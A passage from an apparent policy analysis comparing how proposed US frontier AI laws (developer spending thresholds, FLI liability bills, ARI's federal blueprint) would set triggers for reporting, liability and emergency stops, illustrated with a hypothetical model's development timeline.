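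They compare AI companies with banks. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Similarly, some risks at an AI company don't come from any particular model. A spy might steal a training method, or the company might quietly abolish the committee that reviews risky decisions. Two models could also be more dangerous together than separately, for example if one can plan and act by itself and the other can supply unpublished facts about biological weapons.

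This approach also largely avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. The company would disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or deploying. Between those disclosures, it might also have to report major decisions likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a serious risk. Letting staff use a much stronger model on 10 July would probably qualify, whether the company called it a new model or an update.

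But the trigger then depends on what counts as "major", and a company could divide one decision into 20 smaller ones, just as it could divide an update. Regulating the company establishes who has duties and makes regular reports easy to schedule, but it doesn't determine when the company must finish testing a particular model or put safeguards around it.

A company might also split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. They seem right about subsidiaries, but the planned-spending test is easier to exploit, because a company can say in January that it will spend $950 million and change its mind in the autumn.

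A more serious objection is that the law would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 prices, training the invented model would cost about $113 million. A company that built only this model might spend far less than $1 billion and never be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but they argue the largest developers would still need special rules.

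LawAI prefers compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds for now, although it expects any fixed number to become outdated. A law could instead set the trigger by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. That would include a cheap but capable model, though its developer might not know this until it had tested the model.

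### The Future of Life Institute's liability bills

A law can make the developer pay if its model causes harm, instead of starting duties at a particular event. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses a model, "whether for the person's own use or for use by others", so the invented developer becomes a deployer by 10 July.

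Suppose that on 20 July a staff member uses the model to manage a hospital's software, and a mistake injures patients. A court would consider whether the company's testing before deployment was reasonable, and the company would have to defend letting staff use the model a month before finishing its evaluation. The court would also ask whether the company had retested the model after significantly improving it or changing how it was deployed. This gives developers a reason to take small updates seriously even if none triggers a report.

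It is less clear whether the bill would apply to a model the company has never supplied to anyone. Product liability traditionally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and the bill leaves existing doctrines in place, so a developer could argue that it had sold nothing. The injured patients could reply that the bill makes developers and deployers liable if a defective model causes harm, and that its definition of a deployer expressly includes a company that uses a model itself. The drafters could settle this by adding a sentence.

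The bill also covers more than the institute's summary suggests. Its text defines a developer as someone who has conducted a training run of 10^26 operations *or* who develops, maintains or controls a sufficiently capable general-purpose model. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says that the bill covers only models trained with 10^26 operations.

A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), declares the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model abnormally dangerous. The developer would be liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Liability would cover harm during training in April as well as harm after release, so nobody would have to decide when the model was finished.

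However, this bill covers only companies that both have conducted a training run above 10^26 operations and have a frontier model. A newcomer training its first such model could argue that the bill did not cover it until 15 May.

Liability applies only after something has gone wrong, so it gives the government no information about a model that hasn't yet caused harm. A company also may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. But the threat of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful, especially under the product liability bill, which requires developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years after deployment or release. If the records are missing, the court may assume that they would have counted against the company.

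### ARI's federal blueprint

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2026, combines most of these approaches. It would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Its definition of deployment includes internal use, so the government's safety standards and examinations would apply whether staff or customers were using the model.

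An established company would already be covered when the invented model's training began on 1 March. A newcomer with no earlier training costs might not be covered until its spending reached $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that would happen around 16 June, less than a month before staff started using the model. ARI could cover newcomers sooner by counting planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do.

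Each developer would file a confidential report every quarter on how far it had automated its AI research. It would also have to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. If the company found on 10 July that the new model had greatly increased this automation, its report would be due by 16 July, two months before release. But a model that brought new hacking skills without changing how the company did research would not trigger this filing. Officials would have to learn about those skills through examinations, incident reports or the developer's safety framework, in which the company must state when it notifies the government.

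Senior officials could temporarily stop development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Unlike a rule that applies only at release, this power could stop staff from using the invented model in July.

The plan needs a capable regulator from the start, because government examiners would initially do all the testing and inspection. ARI thinks they probably couldn't keep up as the number of developers and tests grew, so private verifiers might later take over some of the work if enough qualified ones existed. ARI says examinations would take place at critical times in development and deployment but doesn't specify them, so Congress or the regulator would still have to choose them.
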